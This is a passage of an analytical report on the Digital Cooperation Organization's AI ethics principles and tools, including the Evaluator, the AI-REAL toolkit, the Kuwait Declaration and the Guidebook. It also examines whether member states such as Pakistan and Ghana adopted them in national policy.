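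It is also unclear what makes a whole system high-risk. The reassessment schedule applies to systems, but the scores apply to categories, and the DCO gives no formula for the "overall" rating it offers as general guidance. The cautious approach would be to follow the schedule for the worst-scoring category.

Some errors in the guide suggest hasty editing. The chart that summarizes the framework lists the same three specific risks under transparency as under accountability, and none of them is about explaining a decision. It also lists freedom of expression and the right to an effective remedy, which the principles omitted, among the rights that AI can affect. This is an improvement, but none of the chart's specific risks concerns censorship.

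### What the questionnaire can't detect

The DCO collects the description of the system only for statistics. A user who selects "Generative AI" gets the same questions and analysis as one who selects a rule-based system. The DCO therefore can't limit questions about invented facts to chatbot developers, or questions about fake photographs of real people to developers of image generators. A system's reach makes no difference either, unless it affects the answers on severity. Software that decides welfare claims for a whole country goes through the same process as software that sorts one office's mail. A single questionnaire is simpler to maintain and use, but it misses some obvious distinctions.

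Users also grade themselves, and nobody checks their answers. Ignorance may be a bigger risk than dishonesty. A company that has never tested its hiring software for bias may sincerely rate bias as unlikely, while a competitor that tested its software and found bias gives itself a worse score.

The DCO doesn't guarantee that the results are accurate, complete or suitable. It advises users to consult experts for official policy, and notes that an assessment doesn't replace legal compliance or separate tests of safety and performance. The Evaluator could still help a small firm without ethics staff, as a list of things to discuss before a launch. It would be a poor basis for a certificate, because if a ministry accepted only bidders with low scores, every bidder would have a reason to rate itself generously.

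Zawya's *The Digital Cooperation Organization launches the DCO AI Ethics Evaluator* reported that delegates from several member states and companies wanted to pilot the tool.

### A toolkit for national planning

The Evaluator deals with one AI system at a time, so it is little help to a government that wants to know whether its country has the skills, infrastructure and institutions for AI. The DCO created the AI-REAL Toolkit for that purpose. It includes a web portal for assessing a country's readiness and planning its national strategy. The DCO launched the toolkit on 1 October 2025 at a meeting of G20 digital ministers in Cape Town.

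The DCO's announcement, *DCO Puts AI in Action* (2025), described the toolkit as a roadmap "from readiness to adoption". Cyprus Mail presented it as a broader successor to the Evaluator and said it helps countries overcome barriers in "readiness, empowerment, and leadership". Ethics is one of its aims, but its main purpose is to get more countries using AI. In that respect it is closer to the Riyadh AI declaration of 2022 than to the seven principles.

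### The Kuwait Declaration

The General Assembly met in Kuwait on 4 and 5 February 2026 and adopted the Kuwait Declaration, subtitled "Responsible AI for Global Digital Prosperity". Only about five of its 39 paragraphs are mainly about AI.

Two of these paragraphs are general. The ministers recognized that AI could increase productivity and improve public services, but that misuse or uneven adoption could widen social divides and raise concerns about bias, privacy and security. They then set three conditions for AI to bring prosperity. It must be inclusive, benefiting women, young people and small businesses. It must be equitable, which they connected with ethical governance and cross-border alignment. And it must be "scalable", which they defined in terms of trade, entrepreneurship, skills and infrastructure. Human oversight, which was a separate principle a year earlier, isn't one of the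 conditions.

In another paragraph the ministers promised to focus on wider adoption and "measurable outcomes" for AI development, and acknowledged an initiative by Bahrain. In the other two, which concern the DCO's own products, they endorsed the Guidebook and welcomed the operation of the AI-REAL web portal in eight member states and the deployment of the Evaluator.

Most of the remaining text is about trade, investment, data and skills. The ministers approved a model agreement on digital trade, welcomed standard contract clauses for moving data across borders, endorsed a framework for attracting foreign investment in the digital economy, and approved the next phase of a skills program. They also dealt with start-ups, online misinformation, child safety and electronic waste. Some of these paragraphs mention AI, but usually as a reason for another policy, such as allowing data to flow.

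The ministers invited members to use the model trade agreement in negotiations and encouraged all the remaining members to use the AI-REAL portal, but they made no such request about the Guidebook or the Evaluator. The results they cited were commercial, including more than $21 million that start-ups had raised through a DCO program and an estimated $2.1 billion a year in extra digital trade among members by 2028. They did not say how many AI systems anyone had assessed.

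The DCO also placed the paragraph on ethical AI under "Digital Business and Innovation", in a section on the growth of "AI-ready" companies, rather than in the section on digital society, which covers safety. This may only reflect how the secretariat divides its work, but it fits the organization's economic mandate, and the declaration as a whole treats responsible AI mainly as a condition for growth.

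### Bahrain's proposal for a treaty

The discussions in Kuwait went further than the declaration. Cyprus Mail's *Global leaders warn AI is outpacing policy at DCO summit* (2026) reported that Bahrain urged negotiations toward an international AI treaty and offered the DCO as a neutral platform. Several speakers warned that the dangers of the most advanced AI were too great for individual countries to handle alone and called for enforceable global rules. The ministers then held a closed session on gaps in governance, including the lack of binding global mechanisms for advanced AI. None of the DCO's earlier texts had covered this subject in depth.

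Accounts of what came out of it differ:

- In the declaration, the ministers only "note with appreciation" an initiative that Bahrain "wishes to explore with the DCO". The word "treaty" doesn't appear.
- Bahrain's Ministry of Transportation and Telecommunications' *Bahrain participates in Digital Cooperation Organisation 5th General Assembly* (2026) reported that the head of the country's delegation had reiterated support for an "Artificial Intelligence Treaty initiative".
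- In the press release of the DCO (2026), Secretary General Deemah Al Yahya included "initiating negotiations toward an AI Treaty" among the meeting's achievements.
- African Eye Report's *5th General Assembly* (2026) went furthest, reporting that the DCO had already launched its treaty.

The declaration is the best evidence because it is the text the ministers adopted, and it contains no treaty and no mandate to negotiate one. Al Yahya may have meant that preliminary talks about whether to negotiate had begun. A treaty would be a big change for an organization whose work on AI ethics has so far been voluntary, and the cautious wording suggests that not every member was ready for one.

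### The Guidebook

The Guidebook fills a gap in the principles, which give governments little advice on what to do as lawmakers. It is for policymakers, regulators and national AI task forces. The ministers endorsed it in February 2026, but the DCO dates the published version to June.

*The DCO Ethical AI Guidebook for Policymakers* (2026) covers the range of approaches to governing AI, the institutions a country needs, ways to build human rights into policy, and risk assessment. It adjusts the policy choices to a country's maturity, which matters in an organization that includes both Qatar and Djibouti. It also connects the seven principles to categories of risk and gives examples from healthcare, public services and education.

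The Guidebook sorts policy options into soft, medium and hard levers. A voluntary code of conduct would normally count as soft, a law with penalties as hard, and measures such as purchasing rules as something in between. These three categories are more useful than the two in *Responsible AI Governance*, because a government that can't pass an AI law this year may still be able to do more than publish a code.

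The most practical part is a set of three templates that governments can adapt:

- **A national AI law.** This could save a small ministry months of drafting, but parliament would still have to pass the law and someone would have to enforce it.
- **Public procurement of AI systems.** A government can often change its purchasing terms without new legislation. Such terms bind only the companies that want its business, but in countries where the state is a major customer that could be many of them.
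- **Human rights impact assessments.** In these, an organization works out whose rights a system could harm, and how to prevent it, preferably before anyone uses the system. *Rights by Design* had already recommended making them mandatory.

A government could use these templates to turn a "must" in the principles into a real obligation. Their use is also easier to check than a general commitment, because outsiders can compare a country's AI law or tender documents with the DCO's wording. But the Guidebook is voluntary, and a government could follow it while adopting only the soft options.

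### The launch beside the UN dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) noted that the UN had convened all 193 of its member states. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had told the DCO's ministers about the plan in a video message to the Kuwait meeting, which the UN published as *Humanity Must Steer Technology, Not Other Way Around*. He also said he looked forward to working with the DCO on guardrails and shared standards.

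Al Yahya represented the DCO in Geneva on a panel in the main program, alongside people from the AI industry and civil society. The DCO also launched the Guidebook at a side session, which it organized with the International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics and the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency. The launch gave the Guidebook an international audience, but it doesn't mean that the UN endorsed it.

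In the announcement, *DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE Convene High-Level Session* (2026), Al Yahya argued that more than half the world's countries take no part in writing the rules for AI. She added that the world already has enough principles but lacks "the capacity to act on them". That is a fair argument for templates, especially in countries with few specialist lawyers. It explains less about richer members such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which can afford the lawyers and could write binding rules.

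The DCO seems to have published no major AI text since then. Its *Ethical AI* web page also lists a training course, part of a program to teach officials and others how to apply its guidance. In September, Palestine signed the organization's charter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Palestine Signs Digital Cooperation Organization Charter at LEAP 2026* (2026). Pakistan, which took over the presidency of the DCO's council for 2026, named ethical AI among its priorities. It will host the next General Assembly in early 2027, where ministers plan to review progress on the organization's four-year agenda.

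## Whether member states used the principles

The DCO wants its principles to change what governments do. Its overview of the Ethical AI Governance initiative lists aligning members' AI regulations and policies as an objective, with every member upholding fairness, transparency and accountability. A government could show support for the principles by voting for them, trying out a related tool, citing them in a national policy or writing them into law. A vote takes little effort, while a law takes up a parliament's time and then needs someone to enforce it.

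All 16 members of the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) adopted the principles, unanimously according to the DCO. The vote doesn't show which governments meant to act on them. Uptake, meaning a member's use of a DCO text or tool in its own policy, law or administration, is harder to establish.

### What members had before the vote

The DCO's *Responsible AI Governance*, finished before late January 2025, is a useful baseline because it describes the members shortly before they adopted the principles. The table summarizes its findings.

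| Member | Main AI text | Ethical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Proposed law (2024) | Privacy, personal freedoms, non-discrimination, social values and traditions |
| Bangladesh | Draft policy (2024) | Its own list, including fairness, transparency and safety |
| Cyprus | Strategy (2020) | EU AI Act |
| Djibouti | None | None |
| The Gambia | None | None |
| Ghana | Strategy (2022) | OECD and UNESCO principles |
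| Greece | Draft strategy | EU AI Act |
| Jordan | Strategy (2022) | Human and religious values, customs and traditions |
| Kuwait | None | None |
| Morocco | None official; a parliamentary group had presented a bill | None listed |
| Nigeria | Strategy (2024) | Plans for national principles, including fairness and privacy |
| Oman | National program (2024) | Ethical, fair and safe use |
| Pakistan | Draft policy (2023) | No specific principles, but responsible use among its aims |
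| Qatar | Strategy (2019) | Qatari social, cultural and religious norms; international guidelines |
| Rwanda | Policy (2023) | Ethical precautions so that AI benefits citizens |
| Saudi Arabia | Ethics principles (2023), among other texts | Fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, privacy |

The DCO credited nine members with a structured national approach to AI, described Bangladesh, Greece, Morocco and Pakistan as still drafting theirs, and found no AI strategy in Djibouti, The Gambia or Kuwait. The count of nine is a little generous, since it includes Bahrain because of a law that had only been proposed.

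The DCO's influence is hard to prove because member states had other principles and rules to draw on. If Saudi Arabia publishes a new code that calls for fairness and transparency, that won't show the DCO's influence, because Saudi Arabia already had principles on both. Ghana had taken its principles from the OECD and UNESCO. Cyprus and Greece must apply the EU AI Act anyway. A new text from one of the three countries that had no strategy would be easier to attribute to the DCO, but even there, the DCO expected officials to look to the OECD, the EU or the African Union for guidance.

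The DCO also found that only seven members had defined AI and only Jordan and Saudi Arabia had defined ethical AI. It warned that differing definitions could lead to inconsistent enforcement and make cooperation harder. The principles would have been a natural place for a shared definition, but the DCO didn't adopt one.

### Pakistan's policy of 2025

Pakistan is a good test case because it is closely involved in the DCO. It is a founding member, sat on the executive committee in 2025 and holds the council presidency for 2026. Its IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, welcomed the presidency on Pakistan's behalf (Cyprus Mail, 2026), and her ministry is also responsible for the national AI policy.

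The cabinet approved that policy in the summer of 2025, a few months after the DCO's ministers had adopted the principles. Khawaja called it a "national commitment" to responsible innovation, according to Pakistan's Ministry of IT & Telecom's *The Federal Cabinet has officially approved the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2025*. The ministry's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) commits to developing AI in line with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the UNESCO Recommendation. It also refers to "AI for Good", an initiative of the UN's telecommunications agency, but mentions neither the DCO nor the OECD.

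Pakistan's 2023 draft, published long before the DCO Principles existed, only partly explains the omission. The drafters cite the Digital Nation Pakistan Act, which became law in January 2025, so they were still updating their references that year.

The policy cites the UNESCO Recommendation and also borrows its wording. In a passage on gender, the drafters call for more women in AI companies' "top management positions, boards of directors and research teams", which are exactly the words UNESCO uses. The policy's clause on preventing "unwanted harms" and "vulnerabilities to attack" throughout a system's life cycle also follows UNESCO's wording closely. These similarities are much better evidence of UNESCO's influence than a shared commitment to fairness, which could have come from many other sources.

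No comparable wording points to the DCO. The policy does overlap with the DCO Principles on fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight, but all of these were in older texts. It also covers several things that the DCO left out or barely mentioned:

- the rule of law, which is part of the policy's vision statement
- redress when an AI system produces an unwarranted outcome
- public literacy, with a target of making 90% of people with internet access aware of AI

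It would be strange if the drafters had relied on the DCO Principles and then departed from them on just these points.

UNESCO did help them. In July 2025, UNESCO and the telecom company Jazz held a discussion in Islamabad about the draft policy, one of a series of technical sessions on its six pillars (UNESCO, 2025). The chair of the policy committee wrote in The Express Tribune (2025) that UNESCO, Google, Jazz and the mobile industry association GSMA had reviewed the draft and helped refine it.

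Even UNESCO's ideas had made it only into a policy, not a law. The drafters want regular audits, a legal framework with penalties, and an AI directorate within the national data protection commission, but the data protection law they refer to was still a draft.

### Ghana's strategy of 2025

Ghana's new AI strategy covers 2025 to 2035. The cabinet had approved it by February 2026 (Engmann, 2026), and President John Dramani Mahama launched it on 24 April, according to the communication ministry's *Ghana Launches National AI Strategy to Drive Digital Transformation and Economic Growth* (2026).

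In the *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, 2025), the minister describes the strategy as "fully aligned" with the UNESCO Recommendation. The strategy calls for students to learn about the ethical issues the Recommendation covers and for judges to receive training based on a UNESCO toolkit. It also tells officials to share both the OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation with AI developers.

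The DCO is missing from three places where a reader might expect it:

- **Self-assessment tools.** The drafters recommend free tools from the EU, Denmark and Singapore, but not the AI Ethics Evaluator, which the DCO had launched five months before the date on the strategy.
- **International bodies.** They want Ghana to take part in AI governance through the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, UNESCO, the UN's telecommunications agency, the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments.
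- **Acknowledgements.** They thank UNESCO, Smart Africa, German and British government bodies and The Future Society, a nonprofit that led the policy analysis.

These omissions are surprising because Ghana had already taken part in a pilot of the DCO's own readiness toolkit.

The DCO's absence is most likely due to inertia. The ministry held its main consultation workshops in 2022, and the list of tools may date from then. The drafters could have added the DCO later but probably didn't think of it. They mention the Chinese company DeepSeek as a competitor to the leading American AI labs, which suggests that they were still editing other parts in 2025.

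The principles might not have helped member states much with their boldest plans. Ghana wants a globally competitive private lab that builds artificial general intelligence. It also wants a government language model, called GhanaChat, that every agency would have to use. The DCO Principles contain little about general-purpose models, so a drafter looking for guidance on either project would have found mostly general advice.

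The table compares the two countries' references to the three organizations.

| Text | DCO | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's policy (2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Cited as an ethical standard, with some identical wording |
| Ghana's strategy (December 2025) | Missing from the lists of tools, international bodies and acknowledgements | Principles recommended for developers | Main ethical guideline |

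Pakistan and Ghana are only two of the DCO's 16 members, and a document from another member, such as a Kuwaiti strategy or an Omani code of ethics, might cite the principles. Officials can also use a document without citing it. But one of these two countries was about to lead the DCO's council and the other had tested a DCO tool, so both were more likely than most members to mention the organization.

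### Commitments to the OECD and UNESCO texts

All 16 DCO members also belong to UNESCO, so they had a common text in the UNESCO Recommendation more than three years before the DCO Principles. Fewer have formally adhered to the OECD AI Principles. Greece has done so as an OECD member, and Saudi Arabia did so in 2025.

Ghana seems interested in adhering to the OECD text, since its strategy recommends applying to join the Global Partnership on AI, which requires adherence. Two days before Mahama launched the new strategy, a national contact point added the previous version to the OECD's policy database under the title *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2023–2033* (2026). The database accepts policies from governments that haven't adhered, so the entry doesn't show that Ghana has.

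UNESCO's readiness assessment is better evidence of engagement than adherence is, because it requires work from ministries. Ghana has completed or nearly completed one. In March 2026, the government and UNESCO presented the assessment report to stakeholders in Accra, according to the Telecoms Chamber's *Ghana to Launch National AI Strategy on April 24* (2026). Bangladesh was also working with UNESCO on an assessment when the DCO surveyed its members.

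### Pilots and usage figures

The DCO has better evidence that member states used its tools than that they used its principles. In their February 2025 declaration, the DCO's ministers welcomed progress on readiness pilots in Kuwait, Ghana and Jordan. A year later, in the Kuwait Declaration, they reported that the AI-REAL web portal was operating in eight member states, half the membership, but didn't name them. The portal is part of a toolkit that had been launched only four months earlier.

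However, the figure only measures use of the toolkit, and an official could probably complete its readiness assessment without having read the seven principles. The figure also doesn't show whether any of the eight governments changed a policy as a result. Ghana's experience suggests some caution, since its drafters recommended acting on UNESCO's readiness assessment and didn't mention the DCO's at the same point.

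The Evaluator is more closely tied to the principles, but the evidence that member states used it is weaker. The ministers gave no usage figures for it in the Kuwait Declaration, though they were much more specific about other programs. The DCO reported 23 national workshops on its model law for start-ups, more than 500 start-ups in its investment program and over 5,000 small businesses in a training scheme for women entrepreneurs.

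The usage figures may be missing because few organizations have used the Evaluator, or because nobody thought to publish them. Users have to register and select their country, so the DCO should be able to count them by country. Publishing those totals would show how widely the tool is used without identifying any company.

### Writing the principles into law

The people the DCO interviewed in 2024 ranked national AI laws among the best ways to deal with AI's risks. But the binding rules and bills in the DCO's survey (the EU AI Act, Bahrain's proposed law and the Moroccan bill) all came before the principles.

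Ghana may provide the first real test of whether member states use the principles. TechAfrica News (2026) reported in April that the government plans an Emerging Technologies Bill to give responsible AI a legal basis. Ghana's strategy includes ideas the bill could adopt, such as mandatory transparency reports for public-sector AI systems and possibly compulsory insurance for high-risk ones. But the strategy also recommends soft, guideline-based regulation to avoid stifling innovation, so the bill could be quite mild.

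### Human rights in the principles and in practice

The DCO says its principles offer governments clear guidance "with a strong emphasis on human rights protection". Some of its members have poor human rights records, which raises the question of whether the principles restrain them or just improve their image.

In *Responsible AI Governance*, the DCO itself used an outside measure, the AI and Democratic Values Index. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, compiles it and scores countries out of 12 on how well their AI policies reflect human rights, the rule of law and public accountability. In the 2023 edition, DCO members received these scores, among others:

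| Member | Score in 2023 (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Morocco | 8 |
| Nigeria | 7.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7 |
| Ghana | 6.5 |
| Rwanda | 6.5 |
| Pakistan | 5.5 |
| Qatar | 5.5 |
| Bahrain | 5 |
| Kuwait | 3.5 |

These scores are now only of historical interest, and they can't show any effect of principles that the DCO adopted in 2025. They are also easy to misread, because the index draws on government reports, legal frameworks and expert analysis, and a country can do fairly well on formal commitments without giving its citizens much political freedom. For example, Saudi Arabia, where the king appoints the national consultative assembly, scored higher than Ghana, where voters regularly change the government.

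The DCO's explanation of the scores isn't entirely convincing. It says that Morocco, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia did well because they had comprehensive AI governance frameworks or were establishing them, but it also reports that Morocco had no official AI text. The DCO also suggests that Morocco benefited from its representative institutions. That makes more sense, but it is a reason to credit the country's wider political system rather than its AI policy.

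Pakistan's policy commits to upholding human rights and mentions freedom of information. But it also calls for the new AI directorate to issue rules against disinformation and "fake news" from generative AI, without adding any protection for freedom of expression. A government could use such rules against its critics. The DCO Principles would be little help to anyone who objected, because they have no such protection either.

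Local groups may be better placed than an international index to notice such problems. The Pakistani advocacy group Digital Rights Foundation, in *DRF Analyses Pakistans National AI Policy 2025* (2026), recognized AI's potential for the country but raised structural concerns about the policy. It added that its analysis of the 2023 draft was still relevant, which suggests that the government hadn't resolved all the concerns the group had raised two years earlier.

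### The DCO's reply: capacity

The DCO has responded to criticism of limited uptake by arguing that governments need practical help. Asked about the AI-REAL Toolkit in February 2026, Secretary General Deemah Al Yahya told Cyprus Mail that many AI principles already existed but governments often struggled to implement them. She repeated the argument at the launch of the Guidebook that July, according to the DCO.

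Member states differ greatly in what they can do. The consultancy Oxford Insights scored Saudi Arabia 67 out of 100 and Qatar almost 64 in its 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, while the DCO describes Djibouti and The Gambia as short of infrastructure, skilled workers and institutions. It would be unreasonable to expect The Gambia to have produced a detailed AI code within a year or two of the vote.

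A country with more capacity to use AI doesn't necessarily have more capacity to govern it. Bangladesh was well ahead of The Gambia on the index overall, but it scored only 30 for governance and ethics, while The Gambia scored 43. The DCO points out that this measure counts general privacy and cybersecurity laws, so a high score doesn't prove that a country has rules for AI. But even a country without an AI strategy can build on such laws.

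Lack of capacity also can't explain why Pakistan and Ghana didn't mention the DCO in their plans. Both governments wrote long, detailed plans, and mentioning the DCO would have taken one sentence. Unlike the DCO, UNESCO worked with officials while they were drafting. It held discussions on Pakistan's policy and reviewed the text, and it helped Ghana assess its readiness and build ethical principles into its strategy. This supports Al Yahya's view that practical help matters, and suggests that its timing matters too.

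The DCO published the Guidebook in mid-2026, too late to inform Pakistan's policy, which had already been approved, or Ghana's strategy, which had already been launched. Ghana's bill is a fairer test of the DCO's influence, because its drafters can consult the Guidebook's template for a national AI law.
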